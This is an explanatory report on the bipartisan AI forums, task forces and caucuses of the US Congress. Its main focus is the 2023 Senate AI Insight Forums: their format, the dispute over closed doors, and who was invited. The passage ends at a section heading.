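# Bipartisan AI forums, task forces and caucuses in the US Congress, and the policy groups that took part

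## What are these bodies, and how do they differ from congressional committees?

Between 2017 and 2026, members of both parties in the United States Congress set up several bodies outside the ordinary committee system to learn about artificial intelligence (AI) and consider how the law should address it. The best known are the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings that four senators held with invited experts between September and December 2023. In the House of Representatives, the party leaders appointed a 24-member task force on AI in February 2024. Members of both chambers have also formed caucuses, which are voluntary groups of lawmakers with a shared interest. None of these bodies can pass a law or move a bill closer to a vote. Policy groups (organisations outside government that try to inform or change policy, such as think tanks, advocacy groups, research institutes, unions and trade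 associations) still put effort into them.

### How a bill normally moves

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, and its progress then depends mostly on committees. Each standing committee has authority over certain subjects, and the one with authority over a bill's subject is called its committee of jurisdiction. The Speaker of the House refers a bill to every committee with authority over part of the text, while the Senate nearly always refers it to the single committee whose subject predominates. Most bills get no further than committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), and the chair, who always comes from the majority party, chooses which ones get attention.

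If the chair chooses a bill, the committee may hold a hearing, where invited witnesses speak briefly, submit longer written statements and answer questions. A bill can go forward without one. The committee decides whether to advance a bill at the markup, a meeting where members vote on amendments and then on whether to report the bill, which means sending it to the full chamber with a recommendation. In June 2026, for example, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to put the federal AI standards centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

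Even then, the bill is only eligible for a floor vote. In the House, the majority party's leaders decide which bills come up. They can pass a bill by simple majority if they first win a vote on special terms of debate. Most bills that reach the floor instead go through a quicker procedure called "suspension of the rules", which allows 40 minutes of debate and requires two-thirds of those voting. In the Senate, ending debate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. Both chambers must then pass identical text, and either the president must sign it or two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override his veto. If this doesn't all happen within a single two-year Congress, the sponsors have to start again.

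These thresholds are a large part of why members of Congress form cross-party bodies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the majorities that Democrats won in the midterm elections at 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Even a win that large falls short of both two-thirds and the 60 votes needed in the Senate.

*Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno, 2023) distinguishes between two kinds of law. An authorisation permits a programme or agency to exist and act but provides no funds by itself, while an appropriation lets it spend. The chambers' own rules call for the authorisation to come first, but the Constitution doesn't require it, so Congress can fund something it never authorised. A policy group that gets a new programme authorised may therefore see no money for it until the appropriations committees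 act.

### Where outside groups come in

Testimony is the most visible route, and witnesses must be invited. The witnesses at a House cybersecurity subcommittee hearing on AI in June 2026 came from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (a digital-rights group), the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body of AI developers), Google's threat intelligence team and a security company, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

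Groups do much of the rest in private. They ask for meetings with members and their staff, brief them, and offer draft text, which a member can ask the chamber's lawyers to turn into legislative language. They endorse bills or lend their names to announcements. The Computing Research Association, which speaks for computing researchers, welcomed the House task force on the day leaders announced it (*House Leadership Launches Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). Groups also lobby over who chairs committees, which makes sense given how much a chair controls. After the 2026 midterms, more than 50 of them asked Democratic leaders to keep allies of the large technology companies from chairing key committees, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

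### Forum, task force, caucus

In this report, a forum is a series of meetings that congressional leaders convene and run themselves. The AI Insight Forums were hosted by the four members of the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group: Chuck Schumer (D-NY), then the Senate majority leader; Mike Rounds (R-SD); Martin Heinrich (D-NM); and Todd Young (R-IN). They moderated the sessions, invited every other senator, and heard from more than 150 experts. On 15 May 2024 they published a 31-page document, "Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence", generally known as the roadmap. Critics complained that it contained few concrete proposals. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024) recounts Schumer's reply that he had never meant the roadmap to produce legislation, only to inform the committees that would write it.

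A task force has a fixed membership and an assignment. For the Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (the House task force), Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, each appointed twelve members. Obernolte chaired it, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, was co-chair. Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) announced that its members would represent the key committees of jurisdiction and that it would consult those committees on its proposals. Its assignment was to write a report. According to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*, it would not write legislation.

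A caucus needs no leader's blessing. Any members can start one without a law or a change in the rules, as the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (2023) explains, and a great many have. The researchers counted 820 such groups in the Congress of 2021–22, against five in that of 1971–72, and they noted a complaint that the sheer number has drained them of significance. (The word has a second meaning in Washington, the full body of one party's members in a chamber, as in "the Democratic Caucus".)

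| | Standing committee | Forum | Task force | Caucus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates it? | The chamber, under its rules | Leaders who choose to host it | Party leaders | Any interested members |
| Who belongs? | Members of both parties, roughly in proportion to seats | The hosts, with colleagues and outside experts as guests | Members whom the leaders appoint | Volunteers from one chamber or both |
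| Can it advance a bill? | Yes, through a markup | No | No | No |
| Does it meet in public? | Usually, for hearings and markups | No, in the case of the AI Insight Forums | It has no duty to | Its members decide |
| When does it end? | It continues from one Congress to the next | After the last session | When it has delivered its report, or with the Congress | House registration lapses with each Congress, and members can renew it |

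Because these bodies lack formal power, even their leaders, who are among the members most central to AI policy, have to ask House leadership to bring bills to the floor. In a September 2026 letter, ten representatives asked Johnson and Jeffries to take up AI safety bills and to work with the committees of jurisdiction on them, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. The signers included Obernolte and Lieu, who had led the House task force, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and co-chair of the House's older AI caucus.

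### Why members went outside the committees

The four senators gave jurisdiction as their reason. They wrote in the roadmap that AI does not fall neatly under any single committee and that they wanted to complement the committees' work. The Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft released on 4 June 2026 by Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, illustrates the problem. It covered research funding, cybersecurity, school curricula, workforce programmes and safety rules for the largest models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven bills containing most of the package cleared the House Science Committee over the summer, while the safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee as a separate bill, the FRONTIER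 Act. None had reached the floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to recombine the bills for a vote in December.

A second reason, that few members understood the technology, is harder to document, but the leaders' actions suggest it. The AI Working Group began in the summer of 2023 with three educational briefings, including the first classified briefing for all senators solely on AI. House leaders chose a task force chair with a graduate degree in artificial intelligence and a co-chair who described himself as "a recovering Computer Science major". Few members of Congress have technical training, and those who do don't necessarily sit on the committee that receives a given bill.

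Public attention to AI also grew after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could try, in November 2022. By April 2023, Schumer was working on a framework for regulation. Forums could begin within months and draw the heads of the largest technology companies, but they could not ensure that legislation followed. When the House set up its task force in February 2024, efforts to pass AI laws had stalled despite the forums, according to Reuters' *US House forms AI task force as legislative push stalls* (2024).

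Individual members use these bodies to gain a say on subjects that belong to other members' committees. In 1966, as the Vietnam War escalated, a few senators and representatives formed a group on foreign affairs and defence. One of its members, Paul McCloskey, praised it as a source of knowledge free of the committee chairmen's monopoly on information. One aim of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which Beyer and two colleagues launched in November 2026, is similarly to give members outside the committees of jurisdiction a way into the legislative process, according to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus* (2026).

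Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, questioned whether the forums were open and inclusive enough. Observers of caucuses have long argued that they compete with committees, fragment policymaking further and give special interests undue attention. Committee chairs also want to protect their jurisdictions. After the 2026 midterms, Lau and colleagues note, some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a select panel on AI, a special committee that would have taken over some of their work. In October, Jeffries, whom Democrats expect to make Speaker in January 2027, had declined to rule out such a panel.

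### What a cross-party venue offers a policy group

A policy group that wants a law passed will usually need votes from both parties, and a cross-party venue lets it address both at once. Otherwise it has to meet many offices separately, and each may suspect it of siding with the other party. At a hearing, the majority's chair sets the agenda. A Democratic leader and two Republican senators jointly hosted the AI Insight Forums, so attending seemed less partisan.

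Contacts in both parties also remain useful when control of Congress changes. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California has been the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee since 2023, without control over its agenda. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* reports that she is now in line to chair the committee when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. A group that had talked only to the majority would have no existing relationship with her.

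An invitation can also serve as a credential. The AI Working Group published the full list of people who attended its forums, with links to their written statements, so a small research institute could point to a public record that senators had sought its advice alongside that of very large companies. It is unclear how much this was worth, since attendance doesn't show whether senators acted on the advice.

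### The vocabulary of AI risk

Lawmakers and their guests used a few terms repeatedly. *Catastrophic risk* is the risk of very large-scale harm, up to human extinction, such as from mass-casualty weapons made with AI help or the loss of human control over AI systems. The AI Working Group mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in the first paragraph of the roadmap, after job losses, legal questions and national security. *P(doom)* is a person's rough guess at the probability that AI causes a catastrophe for humanity, and two people who give the same figure may have different catastrophes in mind. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though experts have not agreed on a definition.

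Other terms concern remedies. A *capabilities-based risk regime* applies rules to an AI system based on what it can do, rather than its size or use. Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told Frazier that, for biological risks, she preferred this approach to proxies such as computing power. The FRONTIER Act follows the same principle. Such rules only work if somebody finds out what a system can do, which is why there is interest in *pre-deployment evaluation*, or testing a model for dangerous abilities before its release. *Preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted, for three years, state laws on how developers build AI models, and no other provision drew as much opposition.

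On funding, lawmakers often drew on the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a federal advisory commission. The AI Working Group adopted the commission's spending target of at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence.

### Timeline, 2017 to December 2026

- **2017:** House members form the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus.
- **2021:** The NSCAI publishes its final report.
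- **November 2022:** OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- **Summer 2023:** The AI Working Group holds three briefings for senators.
- **13 September 2023:** The first AI Insight Forum takes place; the series of nine ends in December.
- **20 February 2024:** Johnson and Jeffries announce the House task force.
- **15 May 2024:** The AI Working Group publishes the roadmap.
- **December 2024:** The House task force publishes its report.
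- **4 June 2026:** Obernolte and Trahan release the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft.
- **23 July 2026:** The FRONTIER Act begins its course in the House.
- **3 November 2026:** Democrats win majorities in both chambers.
- **19 November 2026:** Whitesides, Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, launch the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus.
- **1 December 2026:** Senate Democrats re-elect Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint House and Senate committee on AI.

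## How did the Senate's AI Insight Forums work?

Schumer announced the forums on 21 June 2023, in a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Senate Democrats published the prepared text in *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. The speech had two parts, one on what AI legislation should aim for and one on how senators should work it out.

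He called the aims the SAFE Innovation Framework, after security, accountability, foundations and explainability. Security included protection from hostile states and criminals who might use AI, and for workers who might lose their jobs to it. Accountability covered problems such as racial bias in hiring, companies tracking children's movements, and artists going unpaid when others use their work. Foundations meant the foundations of democracy, especially elections. Explainability meant that a user should be able to find out, in simple terms, why an AI system gave a particular answer. Innovation was to be the "north star" throughout. Very little of the framework was ready to go into a bill. Apart from a requirement that companies find some way to explain their systems' answers, it consisted mostly of goals and open questions, such as how much the federal government should spend.

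Schumer then argued that hearings alone would not produce good AI policy. At a hearing, each senator asks questions for only five minutes, often on a different issue from the previous senator. By the time Congress acted through hearings alone, he said, AI would "have evolved into something new". He wanted experts who disagreed to argue around a table while senators listened, and he promised "years of work in a matter of months". Committees would keep holding hearings and lead on legislation.

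He had a point about the format, since five-minute turns make it hard to pursue a disagreement between two witnesses. His point about speed is weaker, because Congress had held more than a dozen AI hearings by mid-September, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators to debate* (2023), and three Senate panels each held one in the same week as the first forum.

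The first of that summer's three briefings for senators covered the state of the technology. The second, on 11 July, was classified, and about 70 senators heard from Pentagon, intelligence and White House officials, according to Defense Daily's *Classified AI Briefing to Senators A 'Candid, Wake Up Call,' Schumer Says*. The third, on 26 July, covered where AI was heading, with speakers from federal science agencies and a national laboratory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators hear from government officials at Schumer's third briefing on AI* (2023). Unions, advocacy groups and companies took part later, in the forums.

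### Nine forums in twelve weeks

The four hosts held the nine forums on six days between 13 September and 6 December 2023. Schumer's speech had listed ten subjects, but the hosts merged copyright with transparency, added elections, and held no separate session on AI's role in social life. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who took part in the second forum, told VentureBeat that the lack of a forum on civil rights "continues to be a problem".

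The roadmap's appendix lists the outside participants but not the senators who attended, so the last column of the table below relies on reporters and participants. Most of the column comes from *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023), a running record Miller kept for the online publication Tech Policy Press. The figure for the second forum comes from participants who spoke to VentureBeat.

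| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | Participants | Senators recorded as present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Opening session on AI in general | 22 | More than 65 |
| 2 | 24 October | Innovation | 21 | About 20, including the hosts |
| 3 | 1 November | Workforce | 15 | No record |
| 4 | 1 November | "High impact" uses, such as finance and health | 16 | No record |
| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | 11 besides the hosts, at one or both of that day's forums |
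| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | As for forum 5 |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | 5 besides the hosts |
| 8 | 6 December | Long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios" | 17 | 2 besides the hosts |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 besides the hosts |

The participant numbers are more certain because we can compare two lists. Miller and the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group give the same totals for eight of the nine forums, though a few names differ. For the first forum, Miller lists 22 people and the working group's roadmap lists 31. The roadmap names a second person for each of nine organisations, including Meta, Tesla, Palantir and the Latino civil rights group UnidosUS. These nine were probably deputies, since Axios reported that Schumer had asked morning guests to have a high-ranking deputy present for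 the afternoon.

The senators' column has gaps, but turnout fell too far for the gaps to explain. About two-thirds of the Senate came in September, when the guests included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and OpenAI's Sam Altman. At the session on doomsday scenarios, Miller could name only Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin and Alex Padilla of California besides the hosts. Two of the four hosts were Republicans, but of the 15 other senators on her lists for the last five forums, only Bill Cassidy of Louisiana was. Other Republicans may have attended without anyone noting it.

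VentureBeat's sources counted about 60 Senate staff at the second forum, and Miller describes the eighth as more crowded than usual with guests and congressional aides. Aides were still a useful audience for policy groups, since they do much of the detailed work on bills.

### Inside the first forum

At the opening session, which is the best documented, the guests sat at one large round table in the Kennedy Caucus Room, a Senate meeting room, while the other senators watched. Schumer began with prepared remarks, in which he said the legislators' job was "to listen and learn" (Senate Democrats, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*). Each guest then had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion afterwards, according to *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien,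 2023). The session was scheduled to last at least six hours, split between morning and afternoon.

Only the four hosts could ask questions aloud. The other senators could submit written questions but could not address the guests, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Musk and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, spoke about existential risks, and Zuckerberg raised the question of open-source models (models that outsiders can download and modify). Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, opposed requiring developers to get a licence. Attendees gave reporters these details.

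During the session Schumer asked everyone whether the government should have a role in overseeing AI, and he told reporters that "every single person raised their hands". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, also described the show of hands, which supports his account. Even Warren, who objected to the whole event, said that everyone in the room saw a role for government, according to Fox News' *Warren blasts closed-door Senate AI meeting, calls for immediate regulation*.

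The meaning of the vote is less clear. The question was so broad that Krishna could raise his hand while opposing licences, which Microsoft had endorsed. In their roadmap, the hosts instead wrote that all the guests agreed that government had an important role "in fostering AI innovation while establishing appropriate guardrails". Someone who wanted research grants and a few voluntary standards could agree to that. The vote still had some use. Schumer reminded guests of it at the second forum, and Venkatasubramanian thought it had moved the discussion from whether to regulate to what the rules should be.

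### How the format changed

Later forums were much shorter. The second lasted three hours and the fourth lasted two. The fourth was split between risks and opportunities, and the sixth and eighth were also divided in half. Miller's sources said the fourth forum's format let people speak more freely than they could at a hearing. The hosts could still steer the discussion. At the national security forum, Schumer put his first few questions to Schmidt, who called for more government funding.

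It is unclear whether the other senators ever gained the right to speak. The schedule for the first forum described both that session and the later ones as "a dialogue between experts", and the AI Working Group wrote afterwards only that the four hosts had moderated. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, recalled that senators at the sixth forum were very interested in liability standards. The other senators may have asked him about these, or he may have meant the hosts.

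Participants also submitted written statements. *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, published by Senator Chuck Schumer's office, lists statements under their authors' names, and the roadmap's appendix links to statements from the series. These are the best evidence of what each group wanted from the Senate, but they don't show who responded to whom or whether anyone changed position. The hosts summarized each forum's discussion in one paragraph, usually attributing views to "participants" or "some participants" without naming them.

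### The dispute over closed doors

The hosts kept the press and public out of the discussions, and objections began well before the first forum. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses national AI policies, criticised the closed format in June. Warren said that technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress "behind closed doors with no questions asked" and later called the arrangement a "terrible precedent". Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Some journalists asked how anyone could hold the participants to account, and others dismissed the event as scripted theatre. Cantwell said she didn't understand why the meeting was closed, but found it helpful and historic.

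Rounds gave the clearest defence of meeting behind closed doors. He told an audience the day before that some guests might be "a little bit more candid" in private, MeriTalk reported. According to Fortune (2023), Schumer said that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and he compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American semiconductor manufacturing. His argument doesn't explain why he kept the public out. The day before the first forum, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee had questioned industry figures and other experts on AI regulation at a hearing, and Tech Policy Press published the full transcript.

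Nobody outside the room can test Rounds's claim properly, because there was no open forum to compare. Public accounts of the first session give it little support. IBM had told reporters in advance that Krishna would oppose licences, and Zuckerberg released a script of his prepared remarks, according to Tech Brew (2023). Both men were evidently happy to make some of their views public. After later sessions, many guests described their arguments to Tech Policy Press under their own names. Others did value the secrecy. One person at the first forum would speak only anonymously because of its rules, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). There may also have been franker exchanges that nobody has repeated.

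Warren's complaint about questions was accurate for the first forum, except for written questions. But she went too far in predicting, in Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*, that companies would lobby "without anybody to push back against them". Labour and civil rights leaders sat at the same table, and some guests at later forums did push back. At the fourth, Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI, described how his software had helped Ukraine identify Russian soldiers. A labour leader replied that employers and others had also used such tools to watch workers and unmask protesters. Several people in the room still thought Ton-That got a notable share of the time. Without a transcript, outsiders can't tell how often companies' claims went unanswered.

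The hosts' reports of agreement call for some caution for the same reason. The show of hands had independent witnesses, including a hostile one, but only the hosts' summary supports the roadmap's statement that everyone at the second forum agreed on federal research spending at or above the NSCAI's recommended levels. The hosts also reported that participants at the ninth forum agreed that keeping ahead of adversaries would take robust investment. One participant, Matthew Biggs, the president of a union of professional and technical engineers, told Tech Policy Press that he had objected to calls for "big bets on AI" and asked for strict oversight of the money. He may have accepted the general aim, but the summary gives no sign of any disagreement.

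Participants mostly spoke well of the later forums. After the second, Evan Smith, who runs the supply-chain company Altana, called the senators constructive, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the conversation robust. Agreement between a company executive and an advocate is some evidence that the forum went well, although participants who hope to be invited back have a reason to be polite.

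Their complaints about time are easier to check. At the fourth forum, sixteen people shared two hours, which is seven and a half minutes each even if the hosts never spoke. The planned schedule for the first forum allowed about sixteen minutes each. Dominique Harrison, who studies racial equity in technology, said she had no time to raise her hand again on discrimination in banking. When Miller asked Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, what else she would have liked to discuss, she answered "EVERYTHING". Venkatasubramanian wanted more discussion of specific regulatory frameworks at the second forum, which was an hour longer than the fourth. Schumer had promised a format in which experts could work through their disagreements, but the later sessions left little time for that.

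The hosts remained discreet after the last session. Rounds told reporters on 6 December that the group was considering "five or six" bills but would not name them, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year*. He explained that committees would be less willing to take up the ideas if the four senators claimed "pride of ownership" at the start. Withholding the names was sensible politics, given how committee chairs guard their jurisdiction, but it also prevented the public from matching the bills to the experts' recommendations.

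## Who was invited to the Senate forums, and who was not?

The four hosts of the AI Insight Forums published the names of those who attended but not of everyone they invited, and the two groups may have differed. FedScoop listed participants from JPMorgan, Visa and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA for the workforce forum, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication on identity technology. None of the three appears on the final list for either forum held that day. SAG-AFTRA attended the copyright forum four weeks later, and the two companies aren't on the list for any forum.

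### Two lists of participants

The appendix to the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's roadmap lists the participants in each forum and their affiliations, with 174 entries in total. Miller lists 165, and the nine probable deputies at the first forum account for the difference.

The lists for the other eight forums differ only in who represented the Service Employees International Union at the fourth forum and the American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group, at the sixth. The senators' press releases are less reliable. The release from Senator Chuck Schumer's office for the second forum names 18 guests and omits three, including Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI. The appendix links to Tegmark's written statement.

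Miller also sorted the 108 participants in the first six forums by sector, counting 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society (including think tanks and unions) and 14 from academia. The remaining ten or so included two state officials.

The table below extends the count to all nine forums. It counts each appendix entry as one seat and sorts it by its listed affiliation, or the first if there are two. People listed with a former post at an organisation count with that organisation, so Bill Gates is under companies. Policy institutes based at universities count as policy groups, as do nonprofits that build AI or study it.

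| Forum | Companies and investors | Trade and professional associations | Unions | Policy groups and other nonprofits | Universities | Officials and individuals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening session | 16 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 31 |
| 2. Innovation | 8 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 21 |
| 3. Workforce | 4 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| 4. High-impact uses | 8 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 16 |
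| 5. Elections | 5 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 18 |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 3 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 7 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| 8. Long-term risks | 7 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 17 |
| 9. National security | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 21 |
| **All forums** | **67** | **12** | **16** | **53** | **20** | **6** | **174** |

Companies and investors held 39% of the seats, or 45% if trade and professional associations are included. Excluding the nine deputies, companies held 11 of the 22 seats at the first forum.

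Another person might sort some of these entries differently. Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms, is counted under companies here, while Miller seems to have had a separate category for consultants. For the first six forums, leaving out the deputies, the same rules give 46 seats to companies and associations, 45 to unions and nonprofits, and 15 to universities. These figures are close to Miller's, so the overall split doesn't depend on who does the sorting.

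### Policy groups by outlook

A group's sector is a poor guide to what it wants. The Heritage Foundation and the Brennan Center for Justice are both nonprofits that attended the elections forum, but they rarely want the same laws. The next table therefore divides the 53 nonprofit seats and 16 union seats by outlook, with the forums each group attended in brackets.

| Outlook | Seats | Groups |
|---|---|---|
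| Catastrophic risk | 3 | Future of Life Institute (2), Legal Priorities Project (6), Machine Intelligence Research Institute (8) |
| Security and competition with China | 9 | Special Competitive Studies Project (1, 2, 9), Center for Security and Emerging Technology (8, 9), Center for a New American Security (9), Center for Strategic and International Studies (9) |
| Market-oriented and conservative | 9 | Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (3, 6, 8), American Enterprise Institute (3), Cato Institute (5), Heritage Foundation (5), Hoover Institution (5), TechFreedom (5), Foundation for American Innovation (7) |
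| Civil rights, consumer and progressive | 20 | Center for Democracy and Technology (2, 6), Brennan Center (5, 9), Center for American Progress (3), American Civil Liberties Union (9), Data & Society (8), Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (1), UnidosUS (1), NAACP (2), National Fair Housing Alliance (4), Urban League (4), Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (5), National Coalition on Black Civic Participation (5), Anti-Defamation League (5), Public Knowledge (6), Color of Change (6), AI for the People (6), Common Sense Media (6) |
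| Unions | 16 | AFL-CIO (1, 2, 8), Writers Guild (1), American Federation of Teachers (1), five unions at the workforce forum (3), Service Employees (4), retail workers (6), SAG-AFTRA, NewsGuild and the stage and film crews' union IATSE (7), professional and technical engineers (9) |
| Other nonprofits | 12 | Brookings Institution (4, 5, 7), Center for Humane Technology (1), Humane Intelligence (1), SeedAI (2), EleutherAI (2), Mozilla (6), Allen Institute for AI (7), OpenMined (7), Fidutam (8) |

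The three catastrophic-risk groups had one seat each, at three different forums. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies how to keep very capable AI under human control, and the Legal Priorities Project does legal research on long-term dangers. Neither was well known in Washington. But this outlook was better represented than a count of groups would indicate. Tegmark had helped write the March 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Its signers included Musk, who had a seat as a company head, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had seats at the eighth forum as university researchers.

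The security institutes had nine seats, three times as many. Five were at the forum on national security, as expected, but the Special Competitive Studies Project also had a seat at the forums on AI in general and on innovation. The Project is a think tank, chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, that works on technological competition with China.

Market-oriented and conservative groups held nine seats and were thinly spread, except at the elections forum, which four of them attended. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, held three of the nine seats, including one for the head of its Center for Data Innovation, whom the appendix lists under the centre's name. Civil rights, consumer and progressive groups held more than twice as many seats and attended every forum except the seventh. Unions missed only the fifth.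 Among policy groups, then, senators heard more from the left than from the right, but companies and investors, such as Marc Andreessen of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made much of the case against regulation. The week before the second forum, Andreessen published a manifesto that, in Miller's reading, appeared to equate regulating AI with murder.

The hosts seem to have deliberately paired opponents in some sessions. Andreessen and Tegmark both attended the second forum. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* noted that the third included the president of the left-leaning Center for American Progress and an economist from the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute. The fifth included a Republican election official from Utah and a Democratic one from Michigan.

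### People who came more than once

Miller wrote that Schmidt was one of only two speakers to have attended more than one forum. Miller, Lennett and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*, repeated the claim when the roadmap came out. Neither article names the second person, and the figure is too low. The appendix has five people twice:

- Eric Schmidt, chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, at the first and ninth forums
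- Ylli Bajraktari, its chief executive, at the first and second
- Alex Karp, chief executive of the data analysis company Palantir, at the first and ninth
- Eric Fanning, president of the Aerospace Industries Association, at the first and ninth
- Amanda Ballantyne, director of the AFL-CIO's technology institute, at the second and eighth

Bajraktari first appeared as Schmidt's deputy, so Miller had no reason to count him. The other four still appear twice in her own lists. Removing the repeats reduces the 174 entries to 169 people, which is consistent with the hosts' statement that more than 150 experts took part.

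Few of the people who attended more than one forum represented the public-interest side of the argument. Schmidt, Karp and Fanning, who all had ties to defence, returned for the national security forum. Ballantyne was the only labour representative to attend twice.

Organisations returned more often than individuals did. Microsoft had current staff at four forums, more than any other organisation. Google, Brookings, the AFL-CIO, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Special Competitive Studies Project each attended three. Large organisations could send different specialists to different sessions, as Microsoft did for education and elections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had only one subject to discuss, was invited once. The extra seats still gave the larger organisations more chances to meet the hosts and their staff.

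### Groups without a seat

Several prominent groups are missing from both lists, including the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit that works on catastrophic risk; RAND, a large research organisation that advises the federal government; the AI Now Institute, a policy research group critical of the technology industry; and the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Amazon and Apple are also missing.

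Nothing public explains these gaps. The hosts may not have thought of a group, or may have preferred another with similar views. The group may also have declined, or had nobody free on the day. The hosts did not keep all their critics out. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, publicly called the first guest list perhaps not "the most representative and inclusive", and a colleague of his attended the fourth forum. Suresh Venkatasubramanian told VentureBeat before the series began that closed doors meant "no accountability for what's said", and he attended the second forum six weeks later. Sarah Myers West, the managing director of AI Now, told Bloomberg Government just before the first forum that there was a lot of scepticism about whose views the guest list represented. The Center for AI and Digital Policy and the digital-rights group Fight for the Future had also complained, and neither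 got a seat.

An organization missing from the guest list could also be represented by its members or its trade association. TechNet, a trade group of technology executives, had no seat of its own at the workforce forum, but three of its member companies did. Google, IBM, Meta and Microsoft are members of the Information Technology Industry Council, whose president spoke at the fourth forum. A small nonprofit without large members or allies has no such indirect representation.

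### How the hosts chose

According to the roadmap, the hosts aimed to include three kinds of guest at every forum: developers, deployers and users of AI, from startups to established companies; suppliers of the hardware and software that AI depends on; and people from universities and civil society, including think tanks, unions and civil rights leaders. The hosts did not describe how they picked the people.

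They met most of this aim. Companies and policy groups were at all nine forums. Hardware suppliers were less common, and the only companies known mainly for making chips were Nvidia at the first forum and Micron at the second. The ninth forum had nobody from a university department, but it included a researcher from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

It is less clear who made the final decisions. Schumer's office gave reporters the names for the first forum, and Roll Call's *Musk, Zuckerberg among tech titans converging for Senate AI forum* (2023) published them the day before. Critics treated the guest lists as Schumer's own. In a floor speech the week before, *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*, Schumer said that he and the other three were "sort of steering this effort" and thanked them for helping to organise it. His remarks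 suggest that the four shared some control, but he did not say who could add or remove a name. The hosts published no selection criteria beyond the intended mix, and there is no sign that groups could apply. A policy group that wanted to attend presumably had to know, or be known to, one of the four offices.

### The dispute over balance

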